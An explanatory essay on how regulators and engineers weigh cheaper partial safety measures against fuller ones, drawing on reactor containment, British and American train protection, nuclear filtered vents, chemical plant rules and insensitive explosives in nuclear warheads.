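Suppose that 1 particle in 100,000 leaks everything it contains, and that a pressure-tight building would let out 1% of what reaches it:

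| Leaking particles | Share released without a building | Share released with a building |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.00001% |
| 1 in 1,000, after a shared fault | 0.1% | 0.001% |

With good fuel, the building prevents only a tiny release. After a shared fault, it limits the release to what good fuel would have allowed without the building. The figures are hypothetical and leave out the filters and the graphite, which would also hold back some of the material.

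Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has long criticised functional containment for depending too heavily on fuel quality and on designers' predictions of how accidents will unfold. A pressure-tight building also protects against accidents that nobody predicted and, in a graphite reactor, limits how much air can reach the hot core.

The financial case for omitting the containment building is weaker than it may appear. Omitting it would directly save a modest 3% to 4% of a conventional plant's cost, plus some indirect costs. The saving is probably larger for pebble-bed reactors, because their low power density means that a given output needs several reactors and much more enclosed space. That low power density also helps keep the core safe, so the designers' strongest reason for omitting the building results partly from their own approach to safety.

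### American licensing decisions

In 2018 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the principle of functional containment for reactors not cooled by water. It allowed their designers to show that all the barriers together would keep radiation doses within its limits. In December 2023 it issued a construction permit for Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee that combines coated fuel with molten salt.

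Designers can use passive cooling and still keep the containment. NuScale's 77 MW module, which the regulator approved in May 2025, sits inside its own steel containment vessel.

Natrium, a 345 MW sodium-cooled reactor that the American company TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, is a harder case because it has no conventional containment building and its metal fuel lacks the ceramic coatings of pebble-bed fuel. Its designers rely instead on a series of enclosures and on the sodium, which is at low pressure and absorbs some fission products. The regulator's staff completed their safety evaluation in December 2025, and the commissioners approved a construction permit in March 2026.

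Lyman objected that the staff had put off important questions about the containment until TerraPower applies for an operating licence. By then the plant may be largely built, and adding a pressure-tight building would be extremely difficult. This is Oh and Golay's problem on a much larger scale, since adding capacity or another barrier costs least before construction.

The rules are also changing. An executive order of May 2025 required the regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In 2026 the regulator adopted Part 53, a set of licensing rules for reactors of any type, which specifies the safety functions a plant must perform and leaves designers more freedom in how to provide them. A fixed deadline reduces the uncertainty about licensing time that Eul identified, but it gives the staff less time to examine a design for which operating data are scarce.

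Passive safety might also reduce another layer of protection, evacuation planning. The utilities' requirements of 1990 already called for designers of passive plants to provide a technical basis for simpler emergency plans outside the site. Since the end of 2023, American rules have allowed small reactors and those with new coolants to base the size of their emergency planning zone on calculated doses, so the zone may end at the plant's fence. This saves the owner money and makes more sites usable. It also makes the fifth level of defence depend on the same accident calculations as the levels before it, so people living nearby could be left without a plan for an accident that the analysis omitted.

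## How do regulators choose between a cheap partial measure and a fuller one?

Regulators usually estimate how many deaths a measure would prevent and divide its cost by that number. On British railways, a cheap system that stops trains at selected signals cost less per death prevented than a fuller one that supervises their speed continuously. Once the cheap system had removed most of the risk, the fuller one could prevent fewer additional deaths, so it became even worse value. The method is much less reliable for very rare disasters, and governments have sometimes overruled its results.

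### The price of a prevented death

The cost per fatality prevented is the cost of a measure divided by the number of deaths analysts expect it to prevent. If new signals cost £40 million and prevent one death every two years for 20 years, they prevent ten deaths at £4 million each. Analysts usually count injuries as fractions of a death. In the early 1990s, British Rail valued preventing a serious injury at 10% of the value of preventing a death, and a slight injury at 0.5%.

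Analysts decide whether £4 million is too much by comparing it with an official value of preventing a fatality. This value is the total that many people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, so it does not put a price on any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay £16 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1.6 million to prevent one death on average. The official British value for 2009 was £1.59 million for both rail and road (Evans, 2013, *The economics of railway safety*).

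The benefit-cost ratio is the value of everything a measure prevents, including damage and delays, divided by the measure's cost. A safety measure with a ratio below 1 fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis unless it has other benefits.

The result also depends on the discount rate, which reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. At 8% a year, a death prevented in 20 years counts for about a fifth of a death prevented today. At 3%, it counts for more than half. A high rate therefore makes it harder to justify equipment that costs a lot up front and prevents accidents over decades.

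### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which differs from the ordinary test. Engineers usually describe the requirement as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The main interpretation comes from a case about the death of a coal miner, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Lord Asquith, one of the appeal judges, said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may refuse a measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two. In terms of cost-benefit analysis, an employer may leave a measure out only if

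cost > D × benefit

where D is a factor greater than 1. If D is 3 and a measure would bring £1 million of safety benefits, the employer must pay up to £3 million for it. Neither the Act nor the judgment gives a value for D. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, has suggested factors from 2 to 10, depending on who faces the risk and how high it is.

Evans considers the extra factor out of date. In 1949 there was no official value of preventing a fatality, and the court could look only at compensation payments, which were low. The miner's widow received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. The official value in 2009 was some 60 times higher, so Evans sees no further need for the extra factor. The rail regulator, now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has replied that Parliament would have chosen different words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test. Evans's history explains why the judge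 asked for gross disproportion, but it does not change the law. Nobody knows exactly where the legal limit lies, so managers and their lawyers tend to favour buying the measure when in doubt.

Many railway managers have also followed an older principle that they should prevent every preventable accident. This principle appeals most strongly when the victims are passengers who could not have protected themselves, but it takes no account of the size of the risk or the cost of the remedy.

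### Two ways to stop a train

When a driver misses a red signal, which railway engineers call a signal passed at danger (SPAD), the train can hit another one. SPADs were the most common known cause of fatal train collisions and derailments in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland between 1990 and 2010, accounting for 61 of the 167 accidents whose cause Evans could identify.

Automatic Train Protection (ATP) guards against such errors throughout a journey. Network Rail's *Chiltern Route Train Protection* (2020) describes the version on the Chiltern line, which runs from London Marylebone towards Birmingham. Beacons and cable loops on the track send each train the state of the signals ahead. A computer on board keeps recalculating how fast the train can go and still stop in time. If the driver exceeds that speed, the system sounds a warning and then applies the brakes.

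The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) acts only where engineers have placed its transmitter loops. A pair of loops at a red signal applies the emergency brakes of any train that passes over them. Another pair, some distance before the signal, brakes trains approaching too fast. The first loop of this pair starts a timer on the train, and the brakes come on if the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out. With loops 20 metres apart and a one-second timer, for example, the system would stop any train travelling faster than 20 metres a second, or 72 km/h. Freight trains brake less well, so their timers run longer and the brakes come on at lower speeds.

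TPWS therefore cannot always stop a train before the signal, but it is designed to stop the train before the point where it could hit another one. Engineers fitted it mainly at signals that protect junctions, and also at some speed restrictions and at buffer stops, where the track ends. Between these places, a driver can exceed the speed limit without triggering it.

### The decision against ATP, and two crashes

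In 1988, a signal wiring fault caused a collision at Clapham Junction in London that killed 35 people, so automatic train protection (ATP) would not have helped. But two collisions in 1989 happened after trains passed signals at danger, and the official inquiry into Clapham Junction recommended ATP for the national network. British Rail, the state railway, tried it on the Chiltern line and the Great Western line out of London Paddington.

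The equipment worked, but Evans estimated that fitting it nationally would have cost £482 million over 20 years and brought £57 million in safety benefits, a benefit-cost ratio of 0.12. About £25 million of the benefit would have come from preventing deaths and injuries. At the official value of £784,000 per death, that is equivalent to preventing 32 deaths, with injuries counted as fractions of a death and later years discounted at 8%. Each death prevented would therefore have cost about £15 million, or 19 times the official value.

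The Health and Safety Executive advised that automatic train protection (ATP) was not reasonably practicable and that other investments would save more lives for the money. In March 1995 the transport minister decided against it, on condition that the railways developed something cheaper. Evans (1996), in *The economics of automatic train protection in Britain*, likewise found its costs far outweighed its benefits. Evans later thought the 1994 cost estimate had been too low, which made ATP look better value, and the 8% discount rate was higher than analysts would now use, which made it look worse.

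Two fatal SPADs followed on the Great Western line, one of the two lines that had ATP. In September 1997, a high-speed train whose train protection was not operating passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train, killing seven people. In October 1999, a local train without ATP passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided with a high-speed train, killing 31. The track and the high-speed train had working ATP. ATP is close to a complete measure against SPADs, but only if it is working on the train approaching the signal.

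The Railway Safety Regulations 1999 made train protection compulsory but allowed TPWS wherever ATP was not reasonably practicable. Rail Engineer explains that the two pilot lines therefore had to keep their ATP. The Ladbroke Grove crash made the work more urgent, and engineers fitted TPWS across the network in 2002 and 2003. In its 2003 notice *Train Protection and Warning System*, HSE expected 10,900 of the 28,500 main-line signals to have TPWS by the end of that year.

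TPWS also failed the ordinary cost-benefit test. Evans puts its cost at £550 million and its safety benefits at £99 million, a ratio of 0.18. By making it compulsory, Parliament avoided the question of whether it was reasonably practicable. The cost-benefit ratios alone therefore don't explain why Britain rejected one system and fitted the other. Engineers could install TPWS more quickly, one signal at a time, and two disasters had changed what politicians and passengers were willing to pay for.

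### How much risk did TPWS remove?

Published estimates of the effect range from 60% to 90%, mainly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 70% | TPWS's share of the risk that ATP could prevent |
| About 65% | A forecast of the share of SPAD accidents that TPWS would prevent |
| 60% | The reduction in risk from SPADs, speeding and buffer-stop collisions together |
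| 90% | The reduction in SPAD risk from TPWS and other measures combined |

The usual estimate that TPWS can do 70% of ATP's work is close to a 1999 forecast by Railtrack, which then owned the tracks. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004) reports that Railtrack expected TPWS to prevent about 65% of SPAD accidents at about 20% of ATP's cost. TPWS eventually cost £550 million. If that were 20% of ATP's cost, ATP would have cost about £2.75 billion, far above the 1994 estimate.

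The 60% figure comes from RSSB's *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), published by the British rail industry's safety body. It covers a wider class of accidents, including speeding, against which TPWS is weaker. Suppose SPADs made up 80% of the risk in this class, and TPWS removed 70% of that risk but only 20% of the rest. The overall reduction would be

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

These shares are hypothetical, but they show that 60% and 70% can both be right.

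The 90% figure appears in *Risk Assessment of the Chiltern Train Protection Strategy* (Dray, 2020), a study for Network Rail, which now owns the tracks. It includes the effect of everything else the railways did about SPADs. If TPWS alone left 30% of the risk and only 10% now remains, the other measures must have removed two-thirds of what TPWS left.

The accident record is consistent with these estimates but cannot confirm any one of them. In the period from the fitting of TPWS to early 2012, Evans found no fatal accident that ATP would have prevented. Such accidents were already rare, so eight or nine years without one could be partly luck.

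Slippery rails limit both systems, because a brake command cannot stop a train whose wheels slide. RSSB names low grip as a factor in SPADs that led to collisions near Salisbury in 2021 and at Talerddig in Wales in 2024. Trains at Talerddig already ran under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a modern form of ATP.

### What was left for ATP to prevent

Suppose ATP costs C and would prevent N deaths on a railway with no other protection. Its cost per fatality prevented is C/N. If TPWS has already removed 70% of the risk, ATP can prevent only the remaining 0.3N deaths, and the figure becomes

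C / 0.3N ≈ 3.3 × C/N

Nothing about ATP has changed, but each death it prevents now costs 3.3 times as much. Starting from the 1994 estimate of about £15 million, the calculation gives:

| Preventable risk already removed | Increase in cost per fatality | Cost per fatality prevented by ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | £15 million |
| 60% | 2.5 times | £38 million |
| 70% | 3.3 times | £50 million |
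| 90% | 10 times | £151 million |

The order of the decisions also matters. If ATP costs 100 units and TPWS 20, a railway that has neither can choose ATP over TPWS for an extra 80 units and prevent an extra 30% of the risk. Each additional death prevented costs about 2.7 times ATP's original figure. Once the railway has paid for TPWS, it must spend the full 100 units on ATP to gain the same 30%, which gives the multiple of 3.3.

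In 2001, the joint inquiry into train protection that followed the two crashes recommended that Britain fit the European system on its main lines, to a set timetable. The industry responded in a 2002 report that, with TPWS in place, the accelerated programme would cost £75 million per life saved. Riddington and colleagues mention official or industry values of £1.34 million and £3.22 million for preventing a death on the railway, so the upgrade would have cost 23 to 56 times the value of its benefit. The government accepted the industry's case.

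The same report claimed that the accelerated timetable would cause more deaths than it prevented, because some passengers would switch to the roads, which are more dangerous. That is plausible if the work reduces the number of trains. In a later study of a similar measure, Evans and a colleague examined what would happen if passengers switched because fares rose to pay for the equipment. They found that the overall change in safety would be small.

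The cost of preventing each remaining death rises because TPWS works, so a high figure does not show that the earlier choice was wrong. The people still at risk may see it differently, because their protection now depends on a much less favourable cost calculation than the one ATP failed in 1995.

### Replacing ATP on the Chiltern line

By 2020, the Chiltern line's ATP was nearly 30 years old, and nobody made spare parts for it. Simply switching it off and relying on the existing TPWS would have raised the risk of train accidents on the protected section by about 40%. Dray (2020), in *Option selection report for the Chiltern Train Protection Strategy*, compared nine options. Four of them show how the choice turned out:

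| Option | Cost | Deaths prevented in 30 years | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| More TPWS on the protected section | £20.8 million | 0.098 | £212 million |
| The same, with new TPWS units in the trains | £24.9 million | 0.191 | £130 million |
| New units, and more TPWS as far as Birmingham | £43.2 million | 0.293 | £147 million |
| Full ETCS on the protected section | At least £143 million | 0.182 | At least £786 million |

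The last column divides the cost by Dray's estimate of the benefit, which counts injuries as fractions of a death. The benefits are relative to switching ATP off.

Network Rail and Chiltern Railways, the train company, chose the second option. The new units address a weakness of the old ones, which a driver could reset after an emergency stop before continuing past the red signal. The extra loops also protect trains that never had ATP. Dray estimates that together these changes would make the risk about 2% lower than with the old ATP. The fuller system would have prevented slightly fewer deaths over the period. It would have arrived later and covered only Chiltern's own trains.

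Even the chosen option had a benefit-cost ratio of only 0.012. Dray called its costs disproportionate to the benefit, but described only the costs of full ETCS as "grossly" disproportionate. Cost-benefit analysis alone would have favoured switching ATP off and doing nothing else. Network Rail's managers considered any increase in risk on the protected section intolerable, even if it came with a larger reduction elsewhere on the route, so the cost figures were used to find the cheapest way to avoid such an increase.

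The railways still needed an exemption from the 1999 regulations because TPWS does not supervise speed throughout a journey, and ORR granted it in August 2020. In the decision letter, *Railway Safety Regulations 1999*, Appleton (2020) accepted that the new equipment would provide a similar level of safety. ORR also allowed trains with broken ATP to keep running on ordinary TPWS in the meantime, because withdrawing them would have caused crowding on trains and platforms. Under the plan ORR published, the old system could remain in use until June 2024, and the improved TPWS would be working on all relevant trains by the end of 2027.

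Network Rail did not expect ETCS on the line until after 2035. RSSB expects the national changeover to take 30 years or more and notes that it is not fully funded. TPWS began as a short-term solution, but ORR now says the railways will need it for many more years.

Regulators have also allowed the railways to remove TPWS where it did not improve safety. According to Rail Technology Magazine's *ORR grants Network Rail exemption for the removal of TPWS* (2007), Network Rail's analysis found no safety benefit at about 40% of the speed restrictions in question.

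### Positive Train Control in the United States

Unlike the British minister, Congress chose the fuller system. American regulators had long rejected Positive Train Control (PTC), the American equivalent of ATP, as poor value. Then two accidents that PTC could have prevented killed nine people at Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005 and 25 at Chatsworth, California, in 2008. Later that year, Congress ordered the railways to install PTC by the end of 2015. It then extended the deadline, and the railways finished in December 2020.

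The Federal Railroad Administration, the American rail safety regulator, estimated in 2010 that PTC would cost $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring $674 million in safety benefits. Evans's figures allow a comparison with the British systems:

| | British ATP | British TPWS | American PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million | $13,205 million |
| Safety benefits | £57 million | £99 million | $674 million |
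| Benefit-cost ratio | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Official value of a prevented death | £0.784 million | £1.25 million | $6 million |
| Cost per fatality prevented | £15 million | £12 million | $168 million |
| Decision | Rejected in 1995 | Fitted in 2002–2003 | Ordered in 2008 |

The fatality figures again count each injury as a fraction of a death. The columns are only roughly comparable, because the analysts discounted future years at 8% for ATP, 3% for PTC and not at all for TPWS.

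On this estimate, the United States ordered the system with by far the worst ratio of the three. The regulator acknowledged that Congress had "in effect set its own value on PTC". The safety benefits alone would cover the cost only if preventing a death were worth about 27 times the official American figure. PTC might also let railways run more trains or save fuel, but Evans found these benefits hard to identify and measure.

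Much of Europe also installed more automatic train protection than Britain. In 2009, some form of it covered 99% of Dutch track, 90% of German track and 47% of French track, compared with 4% in the United Kingdom. Governments appear to spend much more in response to accidents that kill many passengers at once than in response to the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents.

### Filtered vents after Fukushima

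Nuclear regulators face the same choice, but for much larger and rarer accidents. During a severe accident, steam and hydrogen can raise the pressure in a reactor's containment until it breaks. Operators can prevent this by opening a vent, but radioactive material then escapes with the gas. A filter on the vent, often a tank of water with a metal-fibre screen, catches most radioactive particles but not gases such as xenon. Several European countries required such filters after Three Mile Island or Chernobyl.

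After Fukushima, the NRC's staff recommended filters for about 30 boiling-water reactors with relatively small containments, at an estimated cost of roughly $15 million per reactor. The calculated benefits were lower than the cost, but the staff argued in 2012 that the filters were still worthwhile as defence in depth because the calculation was so uncertain.

The commissioners declined to require filters in March 2013. The NRC instead chose a cheaper partial measure, ordering the owners to install vents that would keep working in a severe accident. It studied filtering for two more years and dropped the idea in August 2015. By then, further analysis had put the average cancer risk to people living near the plants well below the agency's safety goal. Adding water to the damaged containment could also trap some of the radioactive material without a separate filter.

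A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the assumed accident frequency. Suppose a reactor has 25 years left to run and an accident in which the filter would help happens once in 50,000 reactor-years. The chance that the reactor ever needs the filter is 1 in 2,000. A $15 million filter then pays for itself only if it prevents

$15 million × 2,000 = $30 billion

of harm in that one accident. If such accidents happen once in 5,000 reactor-years, which is closer to the historical rate of core damage, $3 billion is enough.

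For 30 such reactors, the lower frequency implies a 98.5% chance that none of them will ever need its filter, in which case spending the $450 million would prevent nothing. The case for spending it depends on the 1.5% chance that at least one filter will be needed.

### How much weight should rare disasters get?

When British Rail's analysts assessed Automatic Train Protection (ATP) in 1994, the worst ATP-preventable accident they had on record was at Paisley in 1979, which killed seven people. Ladbroke Grove, where 31 people died, came in 1999. The analysts wrote that it was easy to imagine an accident ten times as deadly as Paisley, but they left such accidents out because they knew of no agreed way to put a number on them.

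Riddington and colleagues tried to fill this gap for the line between Paddington and Didcot, where earlier studies had found ATP not worth its cost. They simulated 25 years of accidents. For each year, the program drew a random number of accidents, with a fixed average rate, and a severity for each one. It added up the harm ATP would have prevented and subtracted the system's cost. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each set of assumptions.

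The severities came from 480 accidents, most of them minor. By their figures, the 13 accidents equivalent to five deaths or more caused nearly 60% of the total harm. In the case they considered most likely, ATP's benefits exceeded its costs in 48% of the runs. The median result was a loss of £0.6 million, but the average was a gain of £10.8 million because a few runs included a very bad crash.

They present the simulation as an improvement on the expected-value method, which judges a measure by its average result. But an average that includes the rare crashes also favours ATP in this case. The changes in the assumptions mattered more. With an 8% discount rate, a value of £1 million per death and fewer SPADs, ATP lost money on average and paid off in only 10% of the runs. Their preferred case used a 3% rate, £2.5 million per death and more SPADs. The simulation is still useful because it shows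 how much of the average depends on a few disasters.

Regulators have some good reasons to give rare disasters no more weight than their share of average harm. Nobody can check how likely such disasters are, so an advocate can justify almost any measure by imagining a bad enough accident. The money may also save more lives elsewhere. The £75 million per life saved in the accelerated rail upgrade could have prevented nearly 50 deaths at the official 2009 value, if the government had found and funded such opportunities. According to Evans, three large British studies found that people did not want deaths to be valued more highly merely because they happened in a large accident. One of the studies found about the same value for rail and road deaths, even after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

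Riddington and colleagues cite other research in which people did put more weight on disasters and on risks they could not control. RSSB says conventional cost-benefit analysis often works badly for rare, severe accidents, because analysts apply it to one part of the railway at a time and miss the benefits for the whole system.

The calculation is even less stable for nuclear accidents. The power law that Sornette and colleagues fitted to nuclear losses has an exponent of 0.7. Because this is below 1, the average loss keeps growing as the analyst allows for larger accidents, roughly doubling each time the largest loss considered rises tenfold. An analyst who stops at $10 billion and one who stops at $100 billion will therefore disagree about the value of a filter, even if they agree on everything else. A large release can also force people to leave their homes for years and lead a government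 to close undamaged plants elsewhere, and much of the harm comes from effects like these rather than from deaths.

Leaving disasters out is the hardest position to defend, because it treats their probability as zero. Giving deaths in a disaster extra weight is a value judgement, and the British surveys offer little support for it. When the probability is in doubt, a regulator can publish the break-even point instead of a single ratio. With that approach, the commissioners would have had to decide whether the filter could plausibly prevent $3 billion or $30 billion of harm in an accident.

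## What besides cost keeps a fuller measure from being adopted?

A plant owner who can afford a fuller safety measure may still not adopt it. The basic design may have been settled too early to include it, or those who would pay for it may not be those at risk. Some fuller measures make a product perform worse, and some are too complicated for one organisation to share with another without revealing secrets. Competition can add to all these obstacles, because a rival who skips the measure may win.

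### Too late to build in

The early choice of a basic design limits which safety measures are possible decades later, and engineers often make that choice for reasons other than safety. A railway can add train-stop loops one signal at a time, and a reactor owner can add a filtered vent to a finished containment, but nobody can lower the power density of a finished core.

When two competing technologies both have increasing returns, meaning they improve the more people use them, an early lead can decide the outcome even if the other technology is better. The economist Cowan (1990) explained the history of the light-water reactor this way in *Nuclear Power Reactors*. Light water got its lead from the US Navy, which developed it heavily to drive submarines. A submarine needs a compact reactor, which is close to the opposite of what a core needs to cool itself. The first large American nuclear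 power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, grew out of the naval programme. Gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Cowan and Nuclear Engineering International both attribute the choice of light water largely to non-technical factors.

Suppose the cost of a plant falls by 10% each time the number built doubles. After 100 plants, an established design costs about half as much as its first plant did. A new design whose first plant costs 20% less than the old design's first plant is still 60% more expensive than the old design is now. The new design would match the old design's current cost only after about 23 plants, and few utilities want to buy the more expensive plants that come before that.

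This arithmetic doesn't fit the American industry well, because costs there rose as more plants were built. But water-cooled reactors have other advantages as the established design, such as trained staff, suppliers, and licensing rules written for them. Cowan's premise that light-water reactors were inferior is also hard to prove, because the alternatives were never developed as much. Britain did build a series of advanced gas-cooled reactors, but the first one it ordered, Dungeness B, took from 1965 to 1983 to start producing electricity.

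The Swedish company ABB Atom designed PIUS (Process Inherent Ultimate Safety), a 600 MW pressurised-water reactor meant to rule out core damage altogether. *The PIUS Pressurized Water Reactor* (Hannerz, Nilsson and colleagues, 1990) describes a core connected to a large pool of heavily borated water, with no valve between them. In normal operation, hot reactor water floats on the cold pool water inside the connecting passages, and the pumps keep the pressures balanced so that the two hardly mix. If the pumps stop or the core overheats, the balance fails and pool water flows in. Its boron stops the chain reaction, and natural circulation then carries the decay heat into the pool.

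A concrete pressure vessel holds the whole pool, so an owner could not convert an existing plant to this design. During daily operation, a harmless disturbance in the pumps can also let boron in through the open passages and shut the reactor down.

PIUS had sound physics but lacked a customer for the first reactor. Pedersen (1989), in *PIUS*, explained that ABB had mostly rearranged proven light-water technology and added a few special components. An electrically heated test loop confirmed the basic behaviour, according to Reisch (2007), in *Unusual Concepts of Nuclear Power Reactors*, but this was not a test in a working reactor. In June 1993, the American nuclear regulator told its staff to write up their review of PIUS and stop work until ABB's American subsidiary applied for approval, according to Taylor (1994), in *Closeout and Status of the PIUS Preapplication Review*. The subsidiary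 never applied and instead put its effort into System 80+, a large reactor of conventional layout, which the regulator certified in 1997.

The AP1000 got further because it asked less of its buyers, adding gravity-fed cooling to a familiar type of core.

The Integral Fast Reactor, an American programme that ran from 1984 to 1994, combined a sodium-cooled, metal-fuelled reactor with an on-site plant to recycle its fuel. EBR-II was the prototype, and its 1986 tests were the programme's strongest selling point. Power Magazine notes that in January 1994 the regulator published a review of PRISM, a commercial design based on similar technology, and found no obvious obstacle to licensing it. Congress ended the programme that year, and EBR-II shut down in September.

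The opponents' main arguments were about fuel recycling, not accidents. Uranium was cheap, so there was little need to recycle fuel, and critics feared that the recycling technology would help other countries obtain plutonium for weapons. Supporters replied that the process never produced pure plutonium, and that closing the programme would cost about as much as finishing it. The passive shutdown mechanism did not depend on recycling, but it was cancelled with the rest of the programme.

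The NRC's *Past Non-Light Water Reactor Activities and Pre-application Safety Evaluation Reports* lists reviews of a gas-cooled reactor in 1989 and a second sodium-cooled reactor in 1991, neither of which was built. American regulators did not approve construction of another sodium-cooled power plant with metal fuel until Natrium received its permit in March 2026, some forty years after the tests at EBR-II.

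### The owner pays and the neighbours benefit

Suppose a safer process would cost a chemical company $10 million and prevent $4 million in expected damage to its own plant and $12 million in expected harm to its neighbours. The total benefit of $16 million exceeds the cost, but the company would lose $6 million by adopting the process. Compensation law closes this gap only if the company expects to pay for all the harm it causes. Union Carbide settled the claims from the Bhopal disaster, which killed thousands, for $470 million.

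A regulator can instead order companies to look for safer processes. The US Environmental Protection Agency says its administrator signed such a rule in February 2024. The rule required refineries and chemical manufacturers with the most hazardous regulated processes to do a "safer technology and alternatives analysis". The plants had to first consider Kletz's methods of reducing the hazard, and then passive, active and procedural measures.

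Some of them also had to act on the results. These included refineries that use hydrofluoric acid to make petrol components, plants close to other refineries or chemical works, and plants that had recently had an accident. If practicable, they had to adopt at least one passive or inherently safer measure, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduced the risk by as much. An owner could therefore satisfy the rule with several partial measures instead of a complete one.

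Some refineries use hydrofluoric acid, which can form a toxic cloud that drifts far beyond the site. A 2019 refinery fire in Philadelphia released more than two tonnes of it. Other refineries use sulphuric acid, which is much less likely to form such a cloud. But they need far more of it, and the extra deliveries can move part of the risk onto roads and railways.

The Obama administration adopted an earlier version of the requirement in January 2017, and the first Trump administration repealed it in 2019. The 2024 rule brought it back in a stronger form. Several states and industry groups sued, as Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* (2026) recounts. In March 2025 the court put the case on hold, and the EPA announced the next day that it would reconsider the rule.

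On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed changing this in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The law firm Beveridge & Diamond explains that the proposal would abolish the analysis for existing processes at refineries and chemical plants, and the duty to put practicable measures in place. Williams Mullen, another law firm, adds that new processes in the most hazardous class would still need the analysis.

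In early 2026 the requirement was still law, but plants did not have to comply until May 2027. A final rule based on the proposal could abolish most of the requirement before any existing plant had completed the work. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) predicts lawsuits over the final rule as well, and most of the older cases remain dormant.

Critics of the 2024 rule argue that the federal workplace safety agency already regulates the same processes, so companies have to satisfy two sets of rules for one purpose. Some doubt that the EPA has the authority to impose the second set. Industry groups have also long argued that the people who run a process know best whether a substitute would work, and that a change can create new hazards. The EPA supports its proposal with figures showing that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

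That is a fall of 45%, and it happened without the analysis requirement, because the 2017 version never took practical effect. The fall is reasonable evidence that the older rules, or something else, were working, but it is little help in estimating how many of the remaining 81 accidents a safer process would have prevented. Counting accidents also gives a small leak the same weight as a release that could kill hundreds, although the rule was aimed largely at such releases.

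The people who live next to hazardous plants gain most from a safer process but have little influence over whether a company buys it. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards, Putting Millions of People at Risk* (2026), the analyst Darya Minovi pointed out that these people are disproportionately poor and from racial minorities. She also objected that serious incidents continue to cause preventable deaths and injuries.

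The proposal would limit the analysis to new processes and let the owners of existing plants decide whether to look for something safer. There is some reason for this limit, because a safer process is cheapest to adopt during design, but the present danger to neighbours comes from existing plants.

### Safer explosives that weigh more

A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosive, which squeezes a plutonium core called the pit to set off the nuclear reaction. If the ordinary explosive detonates in a crash or fire, it can scatter the plutonium as fine dust even if there is no nuclear explosion. Insensitive high explosive makes this much less likely. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, compares the two types:

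| | Conventional explosive | Insensitive explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest charge that sets it off | About a thousandth of an ounce | More than 4 ounces |
| Shock pressure needed | About 20 kilobars | About 90 kilobars |
| Impact speed needed | About 100 mph | 1,200–1,300 mph |

A crashing aeroplane can easily be travelling faster than 100 mph, but not faster than 1,200 mph. In the terms used for reactors, this is a very strong partial measure against scattering plutonium. A fire can still melt the pit and release some of the plutonium, so the Drell panel also wanted fire-resistant pits, which can contain molten plutonium through a fuel fire of several hours.

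Insensitive explosive has about two-thirds the energy of conventional explosive per pound, so a warhead needs about 50% more of it by weight to get the same energy. This mattered most for weapons with little room to spare. Three American warhead types still use conventional explosive: the W76 and W88 on the Navy's Trident submarine missiles, and the W78 on some of the Air Force's Minuteman III missiles. The W76, the older of the two Trident warheads, dates from before insensitive explosive was available.

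The designers of the W88 warhead could have used insensitive explosive, but in 1983 the Navy wanted the new Trident II missile to reach its maximum range with eight W88s on board. Using insensitive explosive would have required a modest cut in each warhead's yield, a range reduction of perhaps 10%, or seven warheads instead of eight. Officials also judged the safety gain almost insignificant, since submarine missiles are handled on isolated bases and spend most of their time at sea.

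The Drell panel thought this judgement should be reconsidered, partly because of the missile's layout. The warheads sit in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor to save space, and the motor's high-energy propellant can itself detonate. If a crane dropped a missile during loading, the motor might explode and drive fragments into the warheads from several sides. A propellant that is very hard to detonate was available and would have reduced the range by less than 4%. The panel also mentioned that crews could prevent this particular accident without any redesign by loading the missile first and attaching the warheads afterwards.

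In May 1990 the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported fears that such an accident could devastate towns near the submarine bases in Washington State and Georgia. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, replied that the W88 was safe when properly deployed and met all current standards.

The panel wanted insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits in every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft, and saw no technical reason for delay. For ballistic missiles, it asked for an immediate, case-by-case policy review. It called whether to redesign the W88 a "tough choice" and asked for better data on the risk, the cost and the military effect, but did not say that a redesign was necessary.

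At the beginning of 1990, a quarter of the American stockpile had insensitive explosive. Just over half had or was due to have a different safety measure, which keeps stray electricity from arming the warhead. It blocks the electrical path with two independent switches, called strong links, each of which should fail less than once in a thousand accidents. A weak link, such as a capacitor that heat destroys, disables the warhead before the strong links fail. The House Armed Services Committee panel described this system as relatively simple and inexpensive. The two measures entered the stockpile only two years apart, so how much each one reduced performance probably explains much of the difference in their adoption. But they protect against different accidents, and the electrical system guards against the worse one, an unintended nuclear explosion.

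The military reason for the 1983 decision has weakened since. The panel foresaw that arms treaties might reduce the number of warheads on each missile, in which case a missile with safer warheads could fly even further than the existing one. Outside analysts now estimate that a Trident carries four or five warheads on average. But the end of US nuclear testing in 1992 created another obstacle, because by one estimate, developing safer replacements for the Minuteman and Trident warheads would take 10 to 20 tests. When engineers refurbished the W88 around 2021, they installed fresh conventional explosive.

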